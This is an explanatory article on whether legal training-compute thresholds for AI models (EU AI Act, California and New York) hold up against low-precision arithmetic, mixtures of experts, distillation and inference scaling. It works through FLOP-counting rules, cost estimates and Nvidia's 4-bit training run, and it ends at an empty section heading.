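# Whether training-compute thresholds survive low-precision arithmetic, sparse models, distillation and inference scaling

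## What a training-compute threshold counts and why laws use one

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in law. A developer that uses more operations than this to train an AI model takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. California and New York set theirs at 10^26, as did a 2023 US executive order that has since been rescinded. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of the kind computers use for numbers with fractional parts. FLOP here always means a total number of operations, while FLOP/s means operations per second, which measures a chip's speed.

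### From text to a number of operations

Most of the models in question are language models, which process text as tokens (short words or pieces of words). Given a sequence of tokens, a model uses its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that make it up, to compute a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the developer passes trillions of tokens through the model and keeps adjusting the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Post-training is all the training after that, such as fine-tuning on example answers or reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earned a high score. Inference is the stage when people use the model to get answers, and its parameters stay fixed.

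The usual estimate of training compute comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020). For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N for a model with N parameters, and inference needs nothing more. Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. This costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because every layer of the model now needs two sets of products, one for its own parameters and one to carry the error back to the layer before. The backward pass therefore adds 4N, the total comes to 6N per token, and for D tokens of training text the compute is

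C = 6ND

A hypothetical model has 200 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens of text. It is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token. Each token requires 4 × 10^11 operations in the forward pass and 8 × 10^11 in the backward pass, so the whole training run takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is just over the European threshold and about an eighth of the Californian one. With 4 trillion tokens, the same model would need 4.8 × 10^24 operations and fall below both thresholds.

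The 6ND shortcut is accurate enough for most purposes. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a detailed count for six models of up to 6.8 billion parameters, and the detailed count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the estimate. The main omission is part of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the same passage. Under the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the omitted compute, as a fraction of the 6ND estimate, is the passage length in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it). If the invented model has a width of 16,000, passages of 8,000 tokens add about 4%. Passages of 128,000 tokens would add two thirds, making 6ND a serious undercount.

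One can also estimate the total from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and at that speed would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. The invented run would then take about 64,000 chip-weeks, or 6,400 chips for ten weeks. No real run stays at peak speed throughout, so the estimate must also include utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieves. At 40% utilisation, the same run takes about 160,000 chip-weeks.

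### Why operations came to stand for capability

Pretraining has a built-in score, the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen before. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as parameters, data and compute grow, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with three parts. One is a floor, the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The other two are the penalties for having a finite number of parameters and a finite amount of text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a published chart, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and arrived at these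 values:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

For the invented model, the two penalties are 0.057 and 0.037, which gives a loss of 1.910. If compute grows tenfold and the increase is split evenly, parameters and tokens each grow by the square root of ten. Because both penalties are powers, each such increase shrinks each penalty by a fixed fraction, whatever the starting point.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Part above the floor |
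|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 200 billion | 10 trillion | 1.910 | 0.093 |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 632 billion | 32 trillion | 1.879 | 0.062 |
| 1.2 × 10^27 | 2 trillion | 100 trillion | 1.858 | 0.041 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining avoidable error. The absolute gains are small and keep shrinking, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes is a general property of power laws with low exponents. These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast, because the runs behind the fit used at least a few hundred times fewer operations than the invented model. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested this kind of extrapolation by fitting the formula to small runs and predicting larger ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

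Loss became important for policy because models with lower loss also tended to do better at exams, programming and translation. Anyone who knew the size of a training run therefore had a fair idea, before it started, of how capable the model would be. The models trained with the most compute were also usually the most capable.

How a model is trained also affects its performance. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an earlier one, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. A count of training operations would not distinguish the two models. Their work gave rise to a rule of thumb that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Many developers now deliberately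 use far more tokens per parameter, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, because a small model trained for longer takes little compute to run.

### The argument over thresholds

Heim and Koessler, both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford when they wrote, made the most systematic case for compute thresholds. A regulator has to pick out a few models from a great many, preferably before anyone can use them. Training compute suits that job because it is a single number and easy to calculate. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and will have done so anyway because so much money is at stake. A company that rents out chips can also see how many ran and for how long without seeing the model or its data. Compute is hard to game because, with a given training method, a developer that cuts the operations gets a weaker model, whereas it could hold down a score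 on a particular test and lose very little. Compute also rises with cost, which leaves most university groups and small firms out of scope. Heim and Koessler put the price of the final training run at roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, on an optimistic 2024 rental price.

They claim much less for compute as a measure of danger. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose, and they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They would use the threshold as an initial filter. Crossing it should trigger notification, testing and a risk assessment, and the findings should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although the number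 of users doesn't measure harm either.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker had judged compute thresholds much more harshly a month earlier, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects thresholds in their current form to fail. Part of her evidence is the improvement in small models. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in about two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, with 176 billion. She credits cleaner data, fine-tuning, distillation and access to tools, which add few or no training operations.

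Her other main argument is that compute does not reliably predict what a model can do. Scaling laws describe loss, and while code generation has improved fairly regularly with scale, other skills have improved erratically. She adds that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number. The 2023 executive order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and one such model exceeded it by a factor of six without any obvious change in risk.

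Hooker's leaderboard evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by parameters, while the laws count operations. A small model can still use a lot of compute if its developer trains it on enough text, as happened with Chinchilla. Some of the progress of small models must therefore come from more compute per parameter, which a threshold would count. Her point about prediction is harder to answer, and Heim and Koessler largely accept it. They reply that she overlooks the threshold's purpose as a filter, which does not have to be precise.

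That reply works better when a harmless model lands above the line, because the results of the unnecessary testing correct the mistake, than when a dangerous model lands below it and the threshold triggers no testing. The case for a filter thus depends on few dangerous models landing below the line. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to loosen only gradually, and thought improvements after pretraining were unlikely to lift a model past several generations of larger ones. Hooker expected more dangerous models to fall below the line as small models improved. She would replace the fixed line with one that moves each year to select the top 5 to 10% of models on an index of several measures.

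By 2025 defenders of thresholds had narrowed their claim. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that Heim co-wrote, acknowledges that the correlation between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. It says compute still helps to predict average performance over many tasks but is not a reliable guide to performance on any single one. It recommends using a threshold to find the ten or twenty most advanced models of the moment, and advises against tying the threshold to a fixed level of capability, because better training methods keep reducing the compute that a given level requires. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats thresholds in general as imperfect but necessary, and says lawmakers should be able to replace the metric as well as the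 number.

### Four techniques that strain the count

Computers can store and multiply numbers at different levels of precision by using more or fewer bits. BF16 uses 16 bits per number, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. An operation with fewer bits requires fewer computing resources and is less precise, but it still counts as one operation in 6ND.

A mixture of experts is a model divided into many sub-networks, only a few of which process any given token. The parameters used for one token, called active parameters, can be a small fraction of the total. An estimate of the operations the computer actually performs must use the number of active parameters as N.

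Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The new model's own training run may be short, although a great deal of computation went into the model that supplied the outputs.

Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the number of operations a trained model uses to produce answers. A developer can increase it by having the model write out long chains of reasoning, or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best result. Neither method changes C for the model in use.

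### Counting, tracking and checking

Disputes about thresholds tend to mix up three questions, and a technique can leave one answer intact while it spoils another.

For a dense model trained on passages of ordinary length, the operations can be counted to within about 10%. Heim and Koessler think the finer details hardly matter while the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year. Hooker lists cases in which counting is difficult because the rule is unclear. For example, a law may not specify whether to include inactive experts, integer operations used in place of floating-point ones, or several models that work together in one product.

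Even an exact count of training compute can be a poor guide to what a model can do. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the European threshold as not addressing inference, and accepts training compute as a way to screen models at the training stage but not as a way to govern them afterwards.

Heim and Koessler's point about companies that rent out chips shows that an outsider could check a developer's training compute, but not that anyone does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all the regimes it compared, including those of the EU and the 2023 US order, relied on figures from the developers themselves. None had an independent technical means of confirming that a reported total was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every run it should have.

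## The European rule: how operations are counted towards 10^25

The AI Act sets the threshold of 10^25 but gives few instructions for counting operations towards it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide those instructions, mostly in their annex. The Commission released them two weeks before the duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. But in practice they serve as the rule, because the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act and will base its enforcement on them.

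### Two lines, 10^23 and 10^25

The lower threshold helps identify "general-purpose AI models". The Act's definition depends on whether a model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which is hard to check quickly. The Commission therefore uses an indicative test: training compute above 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. However, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model may be general-purpose below 10^23. The provider of a general-purpose model (the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market) must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

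According to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, the draft guidelines had set this threshold at 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that several of its reference models were poor guides to what the Act should cover because they were academic or non-profit projects. In the final annex, the Commission calculates the compute of eight unnamed models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. The totals range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. The model with the most parameters has the lowest total because its developer trained it on far less text than most of the others.

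The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, so it needs an estimate before pretraining starts. In the notification, the provider gives the total to two significant figures and explains the method. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute, since later training can push the same model above it.

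### What is one operation?

Article 3(67) of the Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". It describes such numbers as an integer of fixed precision scaled by a power of a fixed base. "Fixed precision" means that a format reserves a set number of digits for the integer, and the definition sets no minimum. The largest value in the usual 4-bit floating-point format is 6, or 3 × 2^1, which fits the description as well as any 16-bit number does. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers therefore counts as one operation, just as multiplying two 16-bit numbers does. The Commission confirms in its annex that providers should count all operations equally, whatever their precision.

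Storing a number in memory is an "assignment", so the rule, read literally, counts every such step towards the total. No standard estimate includes these steps, and the Commission's formulas also leave them out.

Integer arithmetic is a more serious gap. Multiplying two integers involves no floating-point numbers, so on its face it adds nothing to the European total, although AI chips can multiply integers and a developer could in principle do much of its training that way. Some low-precision formats, however, store a block of integers with one shared scale factor. If that factor is a power of two, each stored value is an integer of fixed precision scaled by an exponent, and the Commission could argue that it is a floating-point number even though the chip multiplies only the integers. The guidelines do not settle this. The Commission could still designate a model that stayed below the threshold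 by using integer arithmetic, but it would have to justify the designation, whereas above 10^25 the provider has to argue against classification.

The American texts close this gap by counting integer operations as well as floating-point ones. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and since rescinded, counted "integer or floating-point operations", and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same phrase. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and applicable from 1 January 2027, also covers both kinds. None of these texts distinguishes operations by their number of bits. The bill that New York's legislature first passed also required a compute cost above $100 million. Later amendments replaced that condition with a requirement that the developer's annual revenue exceed $500 million, a threshold California also uses for its heavier duties.

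In their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues also recommend counting every operation once, whatever its precision, but they break that rule for BitNet, an experimental type of model with one-bit parameters in which additions replace most multiplications. They divide the 6 in 6ND by about 38, the ratio of a 16-bit model's energy use per operation to BitNet's, to get 0.16ND. For the previous section's invented model, that would cut the total from 1.2 × 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^23. But energy use is not a count of operations, and removing every multiplication while keeping every addition would only halve the total.

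### What goes into the total

Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives three examples of training compute: pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission generalizes these examples into a rule that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This "cumulative" total applies to the 10^25 threshold, while only operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters count towards the 10^23 threshold.

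Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model has generated for use in training. If the data is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the forward passes that produced it, including those for rejected samples. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and the forward passes for all 100 count.

Generating synthetic data can account for a large share of the total. Suppose that a model the same size as the one being trained generates the data, at 2N operations per token, and the developer keeps one token in ten. Each kept token takes 20N operations to produce and the usual 6N to train on. The hypothetical model took 4.8 × 10^24 operations to train on 4 trillion tokens, which is below the European threshold. Adding 1 trillion synthetic tokens takes 4 × 10^24 operations to generate them and 1.2 × 10^24 to train on them, bringing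 the total to 1.0 × 10^25.

If the developer published the synthetic dataset, the compute used to generate it would no longer count, and the total would drop to 6.0 × 10^24. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because a provider may be unable to tell it from other public text. That reason is fair when someone else put the data online, but weak when the provider generated the data itself and knows exactly how much compute that took. The annex has no separate rule for that case.

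Erben and colleagues would exclude reusable synthetic data, although they acknowledge that the recital lists it. They would count a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Generating a stored dataset meets neither condition, because the developer could train other models on it. They add that nobody can tell from a finished dataset how many samples its makers threw away, and they give the example of UltraFeedback, which was built from the answers of 17 models, many with undisclosed compute. Their rule would be easier to apply than the Commission's, but it would leave out 40% of the operations in the example above.

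| Operations spent on | Count for the Commission? | Count for Erben and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, with rejected samples | No, if other models could use it |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during training | No | No, unless the two models train each other |
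| Exploratory experiments | No | No |
| Answering users after release | No | No |

The relevant exemption for DeepSeek-R1's distilled models is the one for parent models, which covers only the parent's own training. If the parent generates private training text for the new model, the Commission's rule on synthetic data still applies to the compute used to generate it.

Inference after release isn't counted, because the recital refers to activities "prior to deployment" and because answering a user doesn't train the model. Training after release does count, because the Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of its large pretraining run as development of the same model. A round of reinforcement learning a year after launch therefore adds to the original total.

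Inference during training also counts, and it can take far more operations than the learning itself. Erben and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move, 540 times the 10^11 it used to learn from that move. They would count the search because the positions it produced depended on what the system had learned so far. Reinforcement learning for language models is similar in that the model first writes an answer, and training then adjusts the parameters according to the answer's score.

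### Two formulas and a 30% margin

A provider may estimate its total from the hardware or from the model's architecture. The Commission's hardware formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips (not parameters, as in 6ND), L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation. One of the eight reference models, an image generator, used 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. With a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the result is 1.08 × 10^23, which the Commission rounds to 10^23.

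The total depends heavily on the assumed 50% utilisation. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20 to 60%, which would give between 4.3 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^23 operations for the same chip-hours. An outsider who knows only the chip-hours has to guess the utilisation, which a provider can measure. The peak speed must also match the precision, because a chip typically performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A developer that measured utilisation against the 8-bit peak but put the 16-bit peak into the formula would report half of the true total. Erben and colleagues state this requirement explicitly, but the Commission's formula refers only to "peak theoretical performance".

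The architecture method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. For dense language models, the Commission accepts the 6ND shortcut, which multiplies six by the number of parameters (written P by the Commission) and the number of training tokens. Its first reference model has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, so the total is 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Repeated text counts each time, so the Commission enters about 10 trillion tokens for another reference model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times. The annex has no separate formula for mixtures of experts, but counting the operations in each pass implies counting only the active parameters, as Erben and colleagues also recommend.

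The annex appears to misstate when the shortcut is safe. In a footnote, the Commission allows it if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Kaplan and colleagues, whom the Commission cites for the formula, apply this condition to the model's width, which is a far smaller number. Any large language model meets the Commission's version. The invented model meets it for 128,000-token passages, because its 200 billion parameters far exceed a twelfth of 128,000, which is under 11,000. Yet the true count for such passages is two thirds above 6ND.

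That would break the annex's accuracy standard. Providers may use any method as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A reported 9.0 × 10^24 is therefore consistent with a true total of up to 1.17 × 10^25, and a model with any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 may have crossed the threshold. The margin only covers honest uncertainty, so a provider that knows its total is 1.1 × 10^25 cannot report 9 × 10^24. Still, a provider whose estimate is just under the threshold has little reason to refine it.

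Erben and colleagues would reduce this leeway by requiring providers to use both methods and take a mean of the two results. Among 23 models with enough published detail, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The regulator could also treat a large difference as a sign of a mistake or an omission. The body of the study recommends the geometric mean, but the annex recommends the harmonic mean. With estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just above 10^25 and the harmonic mean is just below it. Erben and colleagues would also let providers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it.

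### Ways out above the line and ways in below it

Crossing 10^25 creates a presumption, which the provider can contest when it notifies the Commission. It can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, using benchmark results, forecasts and details of the architecture and data. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission will consider how far the total exceeds the threshold. A provider may also argue that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk for some other reason, but it cannot cite safeguards, because the Commission's view is that a model that needs them still poses the risk. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides, and it can reverse an exemption if the facts change.

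The Commission treats "high-impact capabilities" as a standard that rises as the best models improve, while the 10^25 figure stays the same until someone changes it. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations could have been among the leaders when lawmakers chose the figure and be well behind them now. Its provider's case for an exemption therefore gets stronger over time, and granting exemptions model by model partly substitutes for updating the figure.

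The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset and the training compute. The provider's duties start when it learns of the decision, and it can ask for a reassessment after six months. This power is the Act's main way to cover efficient models that a count of operations misses, but somebody has to notice the model first, and the procedure does not oblige a provider below the line to draw attention to it.

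The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25 operations. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for modifying a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25. The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently this large.

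### Changing the number

According to its FAQ page, the European Commission must adjust the 10^25 threshold when technological developments require it. It does so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators to account for better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

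The 2026 amendments to the AI Act mostly dealt with matters other than how operations are counted. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, another law firm's summary, says the amending regulation took effect on 27 July. It set later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, prohibited more practices, and made various clarifications and simplifications. The National Law Review reported that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The amended *Article 3* shows no marked changes to the definition of a floating-point operation, and in April 2026 the Commission's FAQ still gave both the 10^23 and 10^25 thresholds. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests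 for information*.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether developers could apply a definition before training starts, how simple it would be to apply, and whether someone other than the developer could verify the result. Only the legislature can change the threshold, so the state has no quick way to act on a recommendation.

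Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26, the American figure. They argue that 10^25 covers too many models for the regulator's limited staff, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They suggest reviews twice a year and continuous monitoring by a permanent expert body. One option is to keep the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. They estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold that kept pace would have to double every six months.

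Better training methods, by contrast, are a reason to lower the threshold. But Erben and colleagues would do so only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many outdated models along with the few efficient ones. They would instead rely on designation to catch the efficient models. Their case for 10^26 therefore depends on how many models exceed 10^25, which they could not forecast confidently. Their projections for dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

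## Nvidia's four-bit training run: what lower precision changes

In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia reported training a 12-billion-parameter language model on 10 trillion tokens, with most of the arithmetic done in a 4-bit format called NVFP4. No developer had publicly documented a longer 4-bit training run. Nvidia also trained the same model on the same amount of text in FP8, an 8-bit format, so the two runs can be compared directly. They count as equal under the European rule.

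### How a 4-bit number works

A floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits that select a power of two, and fraction bits that select a point between that power and the next. Extra exponent bits widen the range, and extra fraction bits make the steps finer. The speeds below are Nvidia's figures for two versions of its Blackwell chips.

| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Largest value | Peak speed on GB200 | Peak speed on GB300 |
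|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3 × 10^38 | 1× | 1× |
| FP8 | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 2× | 2× |
| FP4 | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 4× | 6× |

With two exponent bits and one fraction bit, FP4 can express only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. That makes 15 values, compared with more than 65,000 in BF16. The computer has to round every other number to one of the 15. Each rounding error is small, but the errors accumulate over layers and training steps and can impair learning, as the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explains in *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*.

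Most numbers inside a language model are much smaller than 0.5, so plain FP4 would round them to zero. The software therefore divides them by a scale factor before rounding and multiplies by the same factor afterwards. In NVFP4, each block of 16 neighbouring numbers has its own factor, chosen so that the largest number in the block becomes 6.

If the largest number in a block is 0.03, the scale factor is 0.005, and a neighbour of 0.012 becomes 2.4, which rounds to 2 and represents 0.010. If the block also contained an outlier of 0.3, the factor would be 0.05, and 0.012 would become 0.24 and round to zero. Small blocks limit how many neighbours one outlier can cause to round to zero. NVFP4 stores each block's scale factor in FP8, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number. It also adds one 32-bit factor for the whole matrix to keep the block factors within FP8's range.

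An older industry format, MXFP4, uses blocks of 32 numbers and allows only powers of two as scale factors. If the largest number in a block is slightly above 3, the ideal factor is slightly above 0.5, and the software rounds it up to 1. Nothing in the block then reaches 4 or 6, so two of the format's few available values go unused. Nvidia compared the formats by training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. The loss was about 1.5% worse than in BF16 with NVFP4 and about 2.5% worse with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss, which would raise the operation count from 4.8 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^22.

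### Keeping the training stable

When Nvidia put every linear layer (the large matrix multiplications that hold most of the parameters) into FP4 without other precautions, training diverged, meaning the loss stopped improving and rose sharply. Nvidia's recipe uses four techniques to prevent this.

The simplest technique is to leave the most sensitive parts in higher precision. Nvidia kept the first two and last eight of the model's 62 layers in BF16, which is 16% of the linear layers. The final layers need more range than FP4 has. Attention and the other sensitive steps also stayed in 16 or 32 bits. So did a master copy of the parameters, because a single update is usually too small to change a 4-bit number.

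Ordinary rounding turns 2.4 into 2 every time, so the errors are all in the same direction. Stochastic rounding avoids this bias by rounding 2.4 to 2 with 60% probability and to 3 with 40% probability, which averages 2.4. Nvidia needed this for the gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter. Applying it to the parameters or to the signals between layers made a smaller test model diverge, because stochastic rounding adds more error than ordinary rounding.

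The random Hadamard transform spreads outliers across a group of numbers by multiplying the group by a fixed matrix of +1s and −1s, suitably scaled. With a group of four, (8, 0, 0, 0) becomes (4, 4, 4, 4), which is much easier to round. A matching transform on the other matrix in the multiplication cancels the first, so the product is the same apart from rounding. Nvidia used groups of 16 with random sign flips, and only in the step that computes the parameters' gradients. The transform takes 16 multiplications and additions for each number, compared with thousands in the matrix multiplication itself, so it barely changes the 6ND estimate.

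The last technique addresses a mismatch between the forward pass, which reads the parameter matrix by rows, and the backward pass, which reads it by columns. If the blocks follow the reading direction, the same parameter rounds to two different values, and the gradient is computed for a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction. Nvidia gives each 16 × 16 square of parameters a single scale factor, so both passes use the same values. Removing any one of these techniques partway through the 12-billion-parameter run increased the loss.

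### The 4-bit model against the 8-bit one

The loss of the FP4 model stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. The benchmark scores, in per cent, were close:

| Benchmark | Subject | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 77.36 | 76.57 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 89.08 | 92.27 |
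| MATH | Competition mathematics | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| MGSM | Mathematics in several languages | 81.87 | 85.53 |
| HumanEval+ | Programming | 59.93 | 57.43 |
| MBPP+ | Programming | 59.11 | 55.91 |

Some scores rose by two to four points and others fell by similar amounts, which looks more like noise than a general decline. Nvidia suspects noise in the programming scores too, though both fell.

A loss gap of 1.5% corresponds to a large difference in model size. The formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted predicts a loss of 2.00 for a model of this size trained on this much text, and a loss 1.5% higher for a model with only 7.1 billion parameters. This conversion is rough, since the formula comes from a different type of model and different text, and the benchmarks show no such drop. But the size of the gap explains why Nvidia looked for a way to close it. Switching to BF16 after 8.2 trillion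 tokens closed the gap completely. Switching only the forward pass at that point cut it to 0.5%, with about 6% of the run's computation in the higher precision.

### The same count at a lower price

The run's training compute is 6 × 12 × 10^9 × 10^13, or 7.2 × 10^23 operations. This is about seven times the lower European threshold of 10^23 and a fourteenth of the higher one, 10^25. The formula does not include precision, so the count is the same for the FP8 run and would be the same in BF16. The Commission also ignores precision, so the legal total does not change either.

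Lower precision reduces the time and energy a training run takes. A GB200 performs four times as many operations per second in FP4 as in BF16, but the layers left in BF16 limit the overall speed-up. If 84% of the work goes four times as fast and 16% stays at the BF16 speed, the run takes 0.84/4 + 0.16 = 0.37 of the original time, a speed-up of 2.7. In *Quartet*, Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025) tested their own FP4 method on a consumer Blackwell card and measured training steps up to 2.6 times as fast as in BF16 and 1.8 times as fast as in FP8. They also note that moving from 8-bit to 4-bit multiplications on a B200, the chip inside the GB200, roughly halves the energy used.

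In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of a training run of 10^25 operations in FP8. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s at that precision. At 40% utilisation, that is 2.88 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour, so the run takes 3.47 million chip-hours and costs $6.9 million at $2 an hour. Clark added half again for bugs and failed runs, bringing the total to $10.4 million.

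The table below repeats the calculation, without the extra half, for other precisions and for the B200. Castro and colleagues quote a B200 peak of 18 × 10^15 FLOP/s in FP4, but this appears to include a feature for skipping zeros that rarely helps in training. The table therefore halves that figure, as Clark did with Nvidia's published H100 speed. It uses 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s for FP4, half of that for FP8 and a quarter for BF16. The B200 price of $4 an hour and the 40% utilisation used throughout are assumptions.

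| Chip and precision | Chip-hours for 10^25 operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 6.9 million | $13.9 million |
| H100, FP8 (Clark) | 3.5 million | $6.9 million |
| B200, BF16 | 3.1 million | $12.3 million |
| B200, FP8 | 1.5 million | $6.2 million |
| B200, FP4 with 16% of the work in BF16 | 1.1 million | $4.6 million |
| B200, FP4 throughout | 0.8 million | $3.1 million |

At these prices, the newer chip is only slightly cheaper per operation than the older one at the same precision, and most of the saving comes from using fewer bits. Actual bills can be much higher. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, puts the cost of a run with about half of GPT-3's training compute at $0.5 million on GB200 chips, and of one ten times larger at $4 million. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, so these costs are equivalent to $25 million to $32 million for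 10^25 operations. Higher rental prices or lower utilisation could explain the difference, and either can affect cost more than the choice of precision does.

Lower precision would have made more difference to a law based on cost, such as New York's original bill with its $100 million condition. On the table's assumptions, 10^26 operations cost $123 million in BF16 and $46 million in mostly FP4 arithmetic, so whether the bill covered a model could have depended on its number format. Chip-hours are similarly weak evidence of how many operations a developer used. An inspector who knows only that a training run took 770,000 B200 chip-hours cannot tell whether it used 2.5 × 10^24 operations in BF16 or 10^25 in FP4.

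### What an operation is worth with fewer bits

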